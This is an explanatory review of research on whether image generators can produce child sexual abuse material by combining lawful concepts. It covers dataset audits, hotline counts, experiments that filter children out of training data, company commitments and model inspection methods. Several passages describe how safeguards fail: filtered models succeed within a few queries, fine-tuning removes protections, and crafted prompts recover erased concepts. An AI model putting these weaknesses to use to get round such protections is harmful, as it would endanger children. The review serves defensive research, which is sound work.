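The composition claim holds for a model trained on LAION-5B if the model would still produce CSAM after training on only the dataset's lawful material. Misuse of such models shows only that they can produce it after training on the lawful material and the abusive images together. Composition explains all of this output if the abusive images made no difference to how often the model produces CSAM, but the claim is wrong for a model that could not have produced any without them.

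The audit measured the contents of the training data but not the models' output, so it could not show how far apart the two rates are. The obvious experiment would be to train the same model with and without the abusive images and compare the results, but the law prohibits it.

In a passage that 404 Media quotes, Thiel's report says that the amount of CSAM in the training data does not necessarily indicate a drastic influence "above and beyond the model's ability to combine the concepts", but that the material "likely does still exert influence". Thiel thus treats both composition and contaminated data as part of the explanation. He told Hendrix that developers had trained early models on images of children, images of adult sexual activity and CSAM, and that the combination enabled the models to produce CSAM.

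Thorn's case study for the Partnership on AI, *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, makes a similar argument. It gives several reasons why one widely misused model is unusually risky, including CSAM in its training data and training on explicit images of adults alongside harmless images of minors. Like Thiel, Thorn does not estimate how much each contributed to the risk.

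The audit did not test whether the abusive images in the dataset made it easier for AI systems to produce explicit images of children. Some news coverage, including TRT World's, reported that they had, which may be true.

The same difficulty probably affects models trained on other data. Thiel suspects that other training sets also contain CSAM to varying degrees. Many websites check images only at upload, so an abusive image posted before the checks began, or before anyone had catalogued it, can stay online, where a web crawler can collect it. Thiel could audit LAION-5B only because it was public. Even a model trained on Re-LAION-5B would not provide a clean test, because LAION could remove only links that matched the lists it had.

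### How much a few thousand images could matter

The suspected images made up about one in 1.8 million entries in LAION-5B. Thiel's highest estimate is five times as many, or about one in 360,000. Developers trained models on parts of the dataset, so a particular model's training data may have included fewer of the abusive images than the audit found.

Captions are another reason to expect a small effect. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION's keyword filter was of limited use because people who post abusive images do not label them openly. If the captions did not describe the abuse, the model would have learned less from the images about producing it on request.

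However, a tiny share of the data can still be many examples. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* found that performance rises with the logarithm of the number of examples. If that holds, going from one example to 3,000 helps as much as going from 3,000 to nine million. Okawa and colleagues' diffusion models began learning to change an object's colour with only about ten blue examples.

The abusive images also contain information that is missing from the lawful data. A few of them could weaken any link the model has learned between sexual content and adults. In the cube example, this would be like adding a few blue cubes to a training set that had none. The model could then learn from rare examples of the combination instead of having to combine two concepts it had never seen together. The experiments with shapes did not measure how much difference a few such examples make.

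The evidence for a strong effect is better for images of particular victims. MediaPost notes that the more often an image appears in a training set, the more likely the model is to produce something like it. Thiel's report, as 404 Media quotes it, says repeated copies of the same abusive image are a problem because they reinforce images of specific victims. A model could therefore produce something close to an image of a real child's abuse even if the abusive images had added little to its general ability.

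None of this gives a value for r₀. Composition remains plausible because diffusion models combine concepts in controlled experiments. The misuse of models trained on LAION-5B adds little to that evidence.

### What hotlines have counted

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that its analysts recorded 449,298 images of child sexual abuse in 2025, of which 4,586 (about 1%) were AI-generated. The count covers only images realistic enough for UK law to treat them like photographs, so it excludes cartoons and other non-photographic material. With videos included, there were 8,029 realistic AI-generated items, 14% more than the year before, according to the Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Subtracting the images leaves about 3,400 videos.

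The number of still images then grew much faster. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the foundation assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as CSAM in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. BRF Nachrichten's *Immer mehr KI-Bilder von Kindesmissbrauch im Netz* (2026) gives the 2025 total used in that comparison as 4,512, slightly below the 4,586 in the foundation's annual data. The reason for the difference is unclear, but it barely affects the trend. At the pace of the first six months, 2026 would end with about 12,600 images, 2.8 times the 2025 total.

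These counts include only material that analysts found and assessed. They can rise because people produce more material or because analysts find more of it. The Internet Watch Foundation also notes that some creators generate large sets of images of the same child, so the number of images does not show how many children they depict or how many people made them.

The counts may also be too low. The foundation's analysts used to treat an overly polished look as a sign that an image was AI-generated, but by 2025 many such images looked like ordinary photographs, so analysts may record some of them as real.

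Thorn found a similar share in a sample of communities dedicated to child sexual abuse. In June 2023, photorealistic AI-generated images made up less than 1% of the CSAM files that members shared there, and a later update found a share of around 1%. But the proportion of AI-generated images that looked photorealistic rose from 66% to 82.8% over the same period.

Some statistics count reports instead of images. Report Remove, a British service that helps children keep intimate images of themselves offline, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed that someone had faked or manipulated an image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that these cases can involve ordinary image editing as well as AI. The number of reports that NCMEC receives can be compared with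 the foundation's image counts only if it is clear what each report contains and why someone classified it as AI-related.

### Why the counts do not reveal where the ability came from

The hotline figures leave little doubt that people can make realistic CSAM with existing AI tools, but they do not show that any model did so by combining lawful concepts. Thorn reports that offenders misuse openly shared models, sometimes after fine-tuning them on abuse images, and also use AI to sexualize ordinary photographs of children.

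Images from a fine-tuned model reveal little about what the original model could do. When someone edits a photograph, the child's appearance comes from the photograph, so the model does not have to generate it from a description. The editing model may still have to depict something it never saw during training, so a successful edit could involve some composition, but it is weaker evidence of composition than an image generated from text alone.

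The Internet Watch Foundation often sees new images of well-known victims. To produce a particular child's face, a model needs pictures of that child, either in its training data or as a starting point, because general concepts of childhood and sexual content are not enough. At least some of the material that hotlines count therefore depends on images of real victims.

The ages of the children depicted are ambiguous evidence of what the models learned from. If models had learned about sexual content only from adults and had to extrapolate to younger people, ages just below 18 should be the easiest to depict. In the foundation's 2025 data, however, the largest group of AI-generated images, 44%, depicted children aged seven to ten. Among other abuse images, the largest group depicted children aged 11 to 13. The foundation suggests that image generators may depict some ages less convincingly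 than others, but the pattern could also reflect what offenders want or which images they used for fine-tuning. Analysts may also miss many images of older teenagers because they cannot tell whether the person looks under 18.

A case report would be much stronger evidence for composition if it identified the model and showed that nobody had fine-tuned it on abuse images, that the image did not start from a photograph of a child, and that the original training data contained no CSAM. The hotline statistics do not include this information. Even with full access to a model and its history, an investigator would struggle to prove that billions of training images included no CSAM, because fingerprint lists cover only known images and classifiers make mistakes.

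## Experiments with a harmless stand-in: removing children from the training data

Researchers are not allowed to count how much CSAM a model produces, but they can train their own models and test them on a harmless combination. Creţu and colleagues chose a child wearing glasses. They trained image models with and without a filter that removes pictures of children, then measured how much harder the filter made it to get a picture of a child in glasses. Creţu presented the results at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, according to *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), a statement from CISPA, the German research centre where Creţu works.

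### Which concept to remove

Creţu and colleagues argue that a developer has to remove at least one of children and adult sexual content from the training data, because a model might combine the two without having seen any CSAM. Removing either one completely also removes all the CSAM, since every such image contains both.

The most drastic option is to remove people altogether. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) describes an early text-to-image model built this way. The team collected several hundred million images from the internet and trained a classifier to find the ones with people, adjusting it to miss fewer than 1% of those images. They checked a fresh batch of 1,024 images and found no people in the ones the classifier had marked as free of people. In their tests, the model trained on the filtered images never produced a recognizable human, even when they tried to make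 it do so.

Finding no people in a check of about a thousand images cannot rule out that a few in every thousand still show a person, which would be hundreds of thousands of pictures across the whole collection. The model may therefore have been trained on a fairly large number of leftover pictures of people and still not have learned the concept. That would fit the thresholds that Okawa and colleagues found with coloured shapes, although this model was also small.

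The filtered model drew a recycling symbol less faithfully than an unfiltered model of the same size, although the filter had not removed such symbols. Nichol and colleagues think the smaller training set was the likely reason. They also found that the filtered model could produce some recognizable facial expressions when they paired it with a second model trained on unfiltered data, so filtering the data for one component does not control what the whole system can produce.

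Creţu and colleagues accept that removing people may be enough to prevent misuse by prompting, but a model that cannot draw people is far less useful than any commercial or open model. They therefore tested a narrower filter that removes only children. Their definition of a child covers any depiction of anyone under 18, including drawings, statues and pictures that show only part of the body. It must be this broad because a model could learn a child's shape from a sculpture and give it the texture of a photograph.

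### Counting queries

To measure how well a filter works, Creţu and colleagues use a security game, an idea from cryptography. A player chooses a way of prompting the model, the model draws a picture, and the player wins if a judge decides that the picture shows what the player wanted. The judge can also consider other qualities the player cares about, such as whether the picture looks like a photograph.

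If each query wins with probability r, the team measures difficulty by the smallest number of queries n that brings the chance of at least one win to 95%:

Q = smallest n for which 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

Suppose a model produces the wanted picture 30% of the time. After eight queries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94.2%. A ninth query raises it to 96.0%, so Q is 9.

When r is small, Q is close to 3/r, so a filter gives real protection only if the success rate is very low. The team suggests that a developer could set a minimum time an attacker should need, such as 20 years. If making and judging one picture takes five seconds, an attacker could make about 126 million queries in that time, so the success rate would have to be below about one in 42 million.

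The measure can show that a defence is weak more reliably than it can show that one is strong. A model whose defence fails after ten queries is clearly not secure, but Creţu and colleagues point out that no number is clearly high enough. Offenders can share the cost of computing and may be willing to wait for days. Q also reflects only the prompting methods people have tried, and a better one might need fewer queries.

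### How well software finds children

A filter can remove only the pictures it recognizes. To measure how many it recognizes, researchers need images that people have already labelled. In *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) built such a set from 10,000 captioned web images of people. Two of them judged, from apparent age alone, whether each image more likely than not showed someone under 18. They found a child in 1,675 images and none in 8,262, and could not agree on the other 63.

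The best method Kireev and colleagues tried found 75.3% of the images with children. Software that reads captions misses many children because captions often don't mention them. One picture of a child has a caption about a stranded whale. Software that estimates ages from faces has trouble when a face is hidden or turned away.

Creţu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, then tested more than 20 methods on this set and on 2,000 labelled images from a second collection. The table shows results for the best method of each kind. The first figure is the percentage of images with children that the method found, and the figure in brackets is the false alarm rate, the percentage of images without children that it flagged.

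| Test images | Caption only | Image only | Image and caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web images | 58.8 (5.9) | 87.9 (10.9) | 93.9 (35.0) |
| Web images with faces | 67.5 (7.0) | 86.1 (7.1) | 92.4 (13.3) |

The method with the highest detection rate, 93.9%, had a false alarm rate of 35%. Almost two thirds of the pictures it flagged had no child in them, so a developer who used it would discard many useful images.

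Filtering would also miss many images of children in a large collection. In the first collection, about 42% of images show people, and about 17% of those show a child, so roughly 7% of all the images show a child. At the same rates, a billion images would include about 71 million pictures of children, and a filter that finds 93.9% of them would miss about 4.3 million.

Higher detection rates in other studies can reflect easier tests. One team cited by Creţu and colleagues reported 99.0%, but it did not count drawings and tested only on child images whose captions contained certain related words. Even a filter that caught 99% would leave about 700,000 pictures of children in a dataset of a billion images. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list as an open problem whether removing 99.9% of the unwanted images would stop a model from learning a concept. In the same dataset,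 that would leave about 71,000 pictures of children.

Cost is another obstacle. Running the best methods on a commonly used collection of about two billion images, one image at a time, would take between 10 and 476 years. Developers can finish sooner by dividing the work among many machines, but they have to pay for the machines.

### Models trained with and without the filter

Creţu and colleagues trained models on two collections. CC3M had 2.3 million general web images with carefully cleaned captions. LAION-Face had 34.3 million images, each with at least one detected face, and its captions were much noisier. For each collection, they trained one model on all the images and another on only those that passed the filter. The two models started from the same parameters and received their images in the same order, so differences between them should come from the filter.

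The filter removed about 27% of each collection but missed some children, so the "filtered" models still trained on pictures of children, though far fewer. The team estimates that at least 9,800 of these pictures remained in CC3M. The most accurate method was too expensive to use on LAION-Face, so the team used one that found 87.3% of the children and left about 519,000 pictures of them. Children still appeared in about one in 170 of the remaining CC3M images and one in 50 of the remaining LAION-Face images.

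The ready-made text encoder was another source of information about children, because it had learned from unfiltered captions what words such as "child" mean.

The team recruited 1,135 people online to judge the pictures, and at least three people rated each one. They rated how confident they were that a picture showed a child wearing glasses, on a scale from −3 to 3. The team counted a rating of 1 or more as a success, so a rater had to be only slightly confident.

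After controlling for picture quality and style, the team found that filtering lowered raters' confidence by 2.4 points for the CC3M model and 2.1 points for the LAION-Face model. But the filtered models could still produce a child in glasses, with a 95% chance of success within 12 queries for the CC3M model and 9 for the LAION-Face model. A second way of prompting reduced these numbers to 9 and 7.

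A value of 12 corresponds to a success rate of about 23% per query. Koltermann reports that filtering required up to ten additional queries, which implies that the unfiltered model needed about two and succeeded at least 78% of the time. The filter thus cut the success rate by more than two thirds, but a determined user needs only a few more attempts to succeed.

When the team modified the filtered models after training, most of the remaining protection disappeared. They conclude that filtering children out of the training data offers limited protection for models a company keeps on its own servers and none for open-weight models.

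Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work even less well for commercial models, because a larger collection contains more pictures that the filter misses. As evidence, they cite the lower number of queries for LAION-Face, the larger of their two collections. However, LAION-Face also consists entirely of pictures with faces, and its filter missed twice the share of children. Any of these differences could explain the lower number, so it is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

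### Older children

The filter also made the children look older. Among the pictures counted as successes, the average apparent age was about 7.5 years for the unfiltered models and about 15 for the filtered ones. After controlling for other differences, the estimated increase was 7.9 years for CC3M and 7.3 for LAION-Face, or about 6.5 years for both with the second way of prompting.

The full shift was probably larger, because these averages include only pictures in which raters thought they saw a child. They leave out pictures in which the filtered models drew an adult instead.

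One would expect this pattern if the models had learned mainly from adults and extended that to slightly younger people. In the experiments with shapes, models also handled values just outside their trained range better than values far from it. But the filtered models had not trained only on adults. The filter may have missed teenagers more often than small children, and the models may simply have learned from those teenagers.

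The figure of 12 queries is the number needed to get a picture of anyone who looks under 18, so a person who wanted something more specific would need more. If only one in ten of those successes met some further requirement, the success rate would fall from 23% to 2.3%, and Q would rise from 12 to about 130, which is still easy to reach with a computer. The older appearance doesn't change the basic legal question, because a depiction of a 15-year-old falls under the same definition of CSAM as one of a younger child.

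### What glasses can stand in for

Unlike sexual content, glasses appear on children in ordinary photographs. The team left these photographs in the unfiltered collections, so an unfiltered model could learn the combination directly, without having to compose the two concepts.

The filtered models probably saw some children in glasses too. If one in 50 of the children the filter missed wore glasses, about 200 would remain in the filtered CC3M images and about 10,000 in the filtered LAION-Face images. The actual share is unknown, but even a much smaller one would leave some. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a filtered model generated a child in glasses by learning from these examples, by combining what it had learned about children and about glasses, or both.

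It therefore mainly tests what happens when a developer makes one concept scarce in the training data. That is still useful, because companies have promised to keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in their training data, and nobody had measured how well this form of separation works.

A test of composition would need a different training set, one that keeps children without glasses and adults with glasses but leaves out every child in glasses. Kale and colleagues did something similar with photographs of celebrities' faces. They trained diffusion models on images of blonde people and images of people in glasses, with no overlap between the two groups. The models could then draw blonde people in glasses, but only once the training set contained enough images of the two groups.

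That is better evidence of composition than Creţu and colleagues' main experiment, but it has the same limits as the other tests on celebrity faces. The two properties affect mostly separate parts of the picture, and the labels are unusually clear.

The two experiments cover different parts of the real problem. One involves children and realistic captions but does not exclude the combination, while the other excludes the combination but does not involve age. Neither involves a concept that, like sexual content, is widespread in lawful data but appears there only with adults.

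Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm that their proxy represents CSAM well. All their test pictures show faces, many do not show the body at all, and any visible body is clothed. Glasses are a small addition to a face, so the proxy may make the task look easier than it would be with sexual content. A more complex proxy would be closer to the real case, but an unfiltered model must first be able to draw it, which might require much larger training sets than they had the resources for.

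Raters also sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a child. This matters more for filtered models, because the people in their pictures look closer to 18. Creţu and colleagues think it would be even harder to judge whether an image is CSAM, because sexual conduct is difficult to define. They argue that developers should aim to make a model useless to offenders, since it may be impossible to determine whether every borderline image is illegal.

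### A stand-in for perfect filtering

The filter in these experiments missed some children, so the results do not show what would happen if a developer removed every one. Creţu and colleagues could not test this directly, because no available method detects every child. As a stand-in, they chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that an existing model could not have seen because the character appeared in November 2022, after developers had trained the model.

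The model could not draw the character from its name or from any of 20 written descriptions, which the team tried five times each. As Nichol and colleagues had found with images of people, ordinary prompts may not produce a concept at all when it is missing or almost missing from the training data.

The team then added the character to the model and asked for pictures of it wearing glasses. The model got 87 out of 100 right. The name may have given the model a hint, because "gatito" means "small cat" in Spanish, so the team repeated the test with the letters of the name scrambled. This time, 85 out of 100 pictures were correct. One author judged these pictures, without outside raters.

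This part of the study gives more direct evidence about composition than the main experiment. The model knew glasses from its original training and learned the character later, yet it usually combined the two correctly. If none of the added pictures showed the character in glasses, and probably few did, the model had to apply what it knew about glasses on other faces to the character. The result also suggests that perfect filtering would not protect an open-weight model, because someone else can add the missing concept back.

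The stand-in is weaker evidence about prompting alone. Nobody can describe Sprigatito exactly in a sentence, and the model had no basis for connecting the name with a particular design. Children have much more in common with concepts that would remain after filtering. They have the same features as adults, and a model trained on adults of many ages has some information about how appearance changes with age. A perfectly filtered model might therefore approximate a teenager more easily than an unfamiliar cartoon character, but the experiment doesn't estimate how closely.

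### Effects on mothers and playgrounds

Filtering out pictures of children also removes the other things those pictures show. Creţu and colleagues first looked for side effects with a standard measure that compares the overall distribution of a model's pictures with that of real ones. They found no significant change in most comparisons, but an average over thousands of pictures can hide changes in a few concepts. They therefore used each model to generate 50 pictures each of a woman, a mother and a playground, and had people rate them.

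The model trained on filtered LAION-Face data had trouble drawing playgrounds. Raters' confidence that they saw one fell by 2.3 points on the seven-point scale, but it did not drop significantly for CC3M. The team thinks the filter removed most of the playgrounds from LAION-Face, because every picture in that dataset contains a face and a face in a playground usually belongs to a child. More than half of the pictures in CC3M show no people, so the filtered dataset probably kept enough empty playgrounds for the model to learn from.

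The filtered models could still draw mothers, and on CC3M raters were even more confident that they saw one. But the mothers looked 12.5 years older on CC3M and 8.8 years older on LAION-Face. One likely reason is that photographs of young mothers more often include a small child, so the filter removes them more often. Koltermann reports that unfiltered models often drew mothers with babies, and that the babies disappeared after filtering. On LAION-Face, the filtered model was also more likely to draw women and mothers that looked like paintings or dolls instead of photographs.

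To find out whether false alarms caused these changes, the team trained another pair of models with filters that raised fewer of them. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older. But on CC3M they still looked more than 13 years older, and the model now drew fewer recognizable playgrounds. Reducing false alarms helped with some side effects but not others, as one would expect if many of those effects come from correctly removing children.

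Creţu and colleagues expect larger training sets to solve part of the problem. With enough data, the training set will still contain plenty of playgrounds after filtering. But more data does not correct a bias in the filter's selection of pictures. If a filter removes most pictures of young mothers and few of older ones, the remaining mothers will be older on average, whatever the size of the collection.

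These side effects matter when choosing a filter. A developer who wants to miss fewer children can make the detector flag more images, but this also removes more pictures of related subjects. In the experiments, the main ability could still largely be obtained even when the filter had a high false alarm rate, so the developer may accept noticeable side effects and still get little protection.

### Comparison with language models

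Filtering has worked better for language models, at least in some tests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on sensitive biology topics from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They also used a proxy, testing the models on related but harmless knowledge. The filtered models did poorly on these topics but no worse than unfiltered models on unrelated ones. The filtering also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, far more than safeguards added after training usually do.

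The filtered image models were much less resistant to modification. One possible reason is that the two filters remove different kinds of information. Specialized biology includes many facts that a model cannot infer from ordinary text. Children look much like adults, so a model trained on many images of adults may need to learn relatively little to draw children.

Language models trained on filtered data have a similar weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that these models could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it with a question. An image model that edits a photograph of a child likewise gets the child's appearance from the user, so removing children from its training data offers less protection in this case.

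In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data of language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out either whole documents or only the relevant words and parts of words. The largest model trained with word-level filtering took more than 7,000 times as much computing to train as an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For document-level filtering, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size, which seems at first to contradict the expectation that filtering becomes weaker as models grow.

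The method also worked when some labels were wrong. A poor classifier could still be effective if the researchers set it to remove more text and trained the model with enough computing power. This is more encouraging than the results with images, where a filter that missed 6% of the children left a model that needed only 12 queries.

The two findings may be compatible because they address different questions. Rathi and Radford measured how far a filtered model falls behind an unfiltered one. That gap can widen even while the filtered model improves, if it improves more slowly. Creţu and colleagues are concerned with how often a filtered model succeeds, regardless of how good an unfiltered one would be. A large filtered image model could be much worse at drawing children than an unfiltered one and still draw one often enough for a person who can keep trying.

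To settle the matter, researchers would need to train image models of several sizes on increasingly large parts of the same collection, filtered with the same detection rate each time. Creţu and colleagues trained at only one scale on each of two very different collections, and each model took about five days to train on four high-end processors.

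## Keeping the two kinds of images apart, and other technical measures

Data separation means keeping depictions of children and adult sexual content out of the same training set. Creţu and colleagues measured one form of it, more than a year after AI companies promised to address the risk of training on both. Developers can also try to remove an ability from a finished model, screen what users request and receive, or inspect models that other people have modified. Which of these measures work depends largely on whether users can download the model.

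### What Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended

In 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human asked developers to avoid data sources known to contain CSAM, to search the rest of their data for it, and to remove and report any they found. The two organizations also recommended data separation, because some models may combine lawful concepts.

The detailed recommendation is narrower than the general principle behind it. It covers open-source models but not closed ones, and developers should "make best efforts" to keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. The recommendation is stricter for models that make people look younger, whose developers should not use adult sexual content at all.

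Thorn expected data separation to have a "significant" impact, the higher of its two grades, by making models harder to misuse or fine-tune and less likely to produce CSAM in response to an innocent prompt. It had not measured these effects. Researchers have since measured only one form of separation, child filtering, and found that it gave little or no protection to open-weight models, the kind the recommendation covers.

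### Four ways to separate the data, and their costs

A developer can leave out adult sexual content, leave out children, leave out both, or train separate models.

For a general-purpose image model, leaving adult sexual content out of the training data usually has the smallest drawbacks. The model gets worse at drawing nudes, which matters to some artists and medical illustrators, and the filter also discards some harmless pictures. Thorn adds that what counts as pornographic depends heavily on context, and that a careless definition can worsen discrimination against groups that already face it.

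Removing sexual content may work better than removing images of children, because a model can infer a good deal about children from pictures of adults but much less about sexual content from ordinary pictures of clothed people. This is an inference, since Creţu and colleagues tested filters for children, not for sexual content.

Stability AI tried this option in November 2022 with Stable Diffusion 2, an open-weight model. The company filtered sexual images out of the training data, and its founder, Emad Mostaque, argued that an open model should not contain both children and sexual content. The filter also removed many harmless pictures of people, and users complained about the results. The following month, Stability AI released version 2.1, which used a less strict filter.

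Leaving out images of children suits a developer who wants the model to produce adult content, but the model then draws families, schools and playgrounds badly. Filtering mistakes are also more serious, because any picture of a child that the filter misses ends up in the same training set as the sexual images.

Leaving out both sexual images and images of children is the most cautious choice, but it removes the most training data. Its main advantage is that an abusive image has to get past two filters. Suppose one filter misses 5% of sexual images and the other misses 6% of images of children. If their errors are independent, 0.3% of images that are both will get through (0.05 × 0.06). In practice, the same images may be difficult for both filters, so the real rate could be higher. Thorn warns in *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year of company commitments, that general filters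 for sexual content can miss CSAM, so developers also need tools made specifically to detect it.

A developer could train two separate models, one on ordinary pictures of people of all ages and another on adults only, including sexual content. Each model keeps the subjects it is meant to depict, but the developer has to pay for two training runs. The adult model also depends on a filter to remove images of children from its training data, with all the problems that Creţu and colleagues found.

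### What companies say they have done

Eleven companies had made the commitments by July 2024. The shared principle commits them to "addressing the risk" of having both depictions of children and adult sexual content in their training data, without specifying a method. Stability AI promised more specifically to separate the two in the training data for all its image, video and audio models. Meta (2024) said it would apply the principles "as appropriate".

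Everything in the table is self-reported by the companies. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's annual progress report, collects the companies' accounts of the year to April 2025, which Thorn did not verify. The table also uses Stability AI's transparency report for the same period and *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026), a statement from Runway, which makes video generators.

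| Company | Reported treatment of training data | Does this separate the two kinds of images? |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphysic | Detects sexual content and keeps it apart from depictions of children | Yes |
| Stability AI | Filters out sexual images; checks part of the data for known CSAM | Yes, if the filter works well |
| Runway | Excludes sexual content involving minors or adults | Yes, if the filter works well |
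| Mistral AI | Removes all nudity | Yes, but it offers no image generator of its own |
| Anthropic | Has begun filtering sexual content out of images collected from the web | Partly, but it offers no image generator |
| Google | Filters out CSAM and other exploitative or illegal content at several stages | Not stated |
| Meta | Filters out CSAM, except in sources it considers already protected | Not stated |
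| OpenAI | Removes CSAM and "other harmful content" | Not stated |

Only Metaphysic describes sorting the two kinds of images and keeping them apart. It makes photorealistic video for film studios from material the studios supply with the consent of the people shown. Metaphysic says its detector for sexual content is about 95% accurate and its age estimation is less reliable, as it had told Portnoff in 2024. Thorn had aimed the detailed recommendation on separating data at open models, but Metaphysic's models are closed to anyone outside the company.

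Stability AI and Runway try to remove all sexual content, which achieves the same goal if their filters catch enough of it. Neither company's statement gives an error rate for the filters. Stability AI reports finding no CSAM in its training data, but it compared only a subset of that data with lists of known abusive images.

A company listed as "Not stated" may still separate the images without disclosing it, and OpenAI's "other harmful content" could include pornography. But these accounts mostly describe removing CSAM, which doesn't address the risk that a model will combine concepts it learned from separate images. Removal is still necessary, since Google reports that in 2025 it found CSAM in datasets it was preparing for training.

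Thorn reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. It wrote that removing CSAM from training data "isn't enough" and that more companies need measures against compositional generalization.

### Blocking one combination and keeping both ingredients

Data separation prevents an unlawful combination by removing a lawful subject. A better model would be able to draw children and, if the developer wants, adult sexual content, but unable to combine them. Kale and colleagues call this unwanted combination "concept fusion".

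Several lines of research might help. A developer could keep sensitive material in a separate store that the model uses while it runs, then disconnect the store when necessary. Developers could build models that identify the concepts behind each output, so that a program could stop generation if it detects a forbidden combination. Researchers could also try to find and weaken the parts of a network that join the concepts.

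None of these measures is ready for use against CSAM. Researchers usually find out what a part of an image model does by generating pictures and seeing what changes, which they cannot lawfully do with CSAM. A separate store works only if software can reliably decide what belongs in it, and using one may make harmless pictures worse. Some material, such as medical images of children, is also hard to sort.

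Developers may also be unable to remove the forbidden combination alone. In the simplest theory of composition, a model combines every pair of concepts by the same mechanism, adding their separate effects, so no component is dedicated to the forbidden pair. Weakening that mechanism would also damage harmless combinations, such as a child wearing glasses. The developer would instead have to add something that detects when both concepts are active, and then stop users from removing it.

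### Why erasing a concept gives weaker guarantees

If someone discovers a problem after training, the most reliable remedy is to retrain the model on clean data. This can be too expensive, and the person who found the problem may have no influence over the company that built the model. Concept erasure, a cheaper method, changes a finished model's parameters so that the model no longer responds to a concept.

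Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, describe the general aim as moving the parameters towards those of a model that had never learned the concept. In one simple version, the developer trains the network until its noise estimate for a description c of the concept matches the original network's estimate for a blank caption:

ε_new(x_s, s, c) ≈ ε_old(x_s, s, blank)

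The description then no longer steers the picture towards the concept. The developer needs only a written description, with no examples of the forbidden images.

However, this training changes how the model responds to the descriptions the developer used, but does not guarantee that the concept is completely gone. According to Kale and colleagues, users can sometimes still generate an erased concept with carefully constructed prompts, and existing methods offer only probabilistic guarantees.

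Such a guarantee can be weak even after many tests. If n independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 failures, the true rate could still be about one in 3,300. The result would also apply only to the kinds of prompts tested.

Kale and colleagues argue that CSAM calls instead for exact unlearning, which guarantees that the abusive training images have no effect on the model's output. This would protect victims from having their images reproduced, but it would not by itself prevent composition, which requires no abusive training images.

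### Hosted services and open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards outside the model. Stability AI says it screens prompts and outputs on its hosted service and compares uploaded images with known CSAM. McDowell says Runway also reviews flagged material by hand and permanently bans users who break its rule against sexual content involving children. Runway sent 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025.

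These safeguards matter because they make repeated attempts risky. Suppose a model produces a forbidden picture in 23% of attempts, the rate at which Creţu and colleagues' filtered model drew a child in glasses. Someone running the model on their own computer has a 95% chance of success within 12 attempts. If a hosted service instead detects 90% of attempts, whether or not they would have worked, and closes the account at the first detection, the chance of getting a picture before the account is closed is about 2.5%. Success then depends on detection as well as the model's ability, though real services may detect fewer attempts and banned users may open new accounts.

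Once people can download a model, the developer loses the most effective safeguards, which are monitoring prompts, checking the generated images and closing accounts. The remaining protection has to be built into the parameters through filtered training data, concept erasure or further safety training, and anyone who has the parameters can change them. Kale and colleagues report that users can easily reverse safety training on open models, and that most AI-generated abusive material currently comes from open-source models.

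Kale and colleagues consider resistance to harmful fine-tuning one of the most urgent problems. Other researchers have built models that deteriorate when someone fine-tunes them for a forbidden task. A version for child safety, which Kale and colleagues describe as largely unexplored, would have to allow fine-tuning on pictures of children or on adult sexual content, but not on both. Existing methods also often require developers to train on examples of the task they want to block, which is illegal in this case.

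Thorn says companies releasing open-weight models should at least keep the safeguards that can accompany a release, including cleaned training data, a way to report misuse and documented testing. Data separation is another such safeguard. Even if someone can later add the missing concept to the model, doing so takes suitable images, some skill and computing time, whereas a model trained without data separation would have required only a prompt.

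### Inspecting modified models without producing images

Websites where people share modified open-weight models are another place to intervene. Many of these modifications are adapters, small files that change how a base model behaves, often made with a fine-tuning technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, users of one platform trained hundreds of thousands of adapters in a single month, far too many for staff to test by hand, even if the law allowed it.

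Suriyakumar and colleagues, who work at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed an alternative called Gaussian probing. The program adds an adapter to its base model and feeds in arrays of random noise, without a prompt. It records the network's internal responses at several denoising steps but never turns the result into an image. If H(Δ, νⱼ) is the average internal response to noise array νⱼ with adapter Δ in place, the adapter's fingerprint is the mean over m arrays:

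Φ(Δ) = (1/m) · Σⱼ H(Δ, νⱼ)

A classifier trained on adapters of known purpose learns which fingerprints belong to harmless material, adult sexual content and CSAM. The team used random noise as input because inputs optimized to reveal a harmful ability might have come close to producing CSAM, and developing them could have counted as intent to produce it.

To check what the fingerprints reflect, the team first trained 2,000 adapters on lawful material, half of it adult sexual content, and varied the training settings at random. For two of the three base models, the fingerprints distinguished adult from harmless material but barely distinguished one harmless dataset from another. This suggests that the method mostly detects the kind of content, not features specific to one dataset. For the third model, the fingerprints seemed to reflect both.

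The team then tested adapters that offenders had specialized for CSAM (18, 34 and 74 for the three base models). It accessed these through authorized organizations and did not handle any abusive images. For comparison, it used about 1,000 adapters from a public platform that were made for harmless or adult material. Gaussian probing identified every CSAM adapter.

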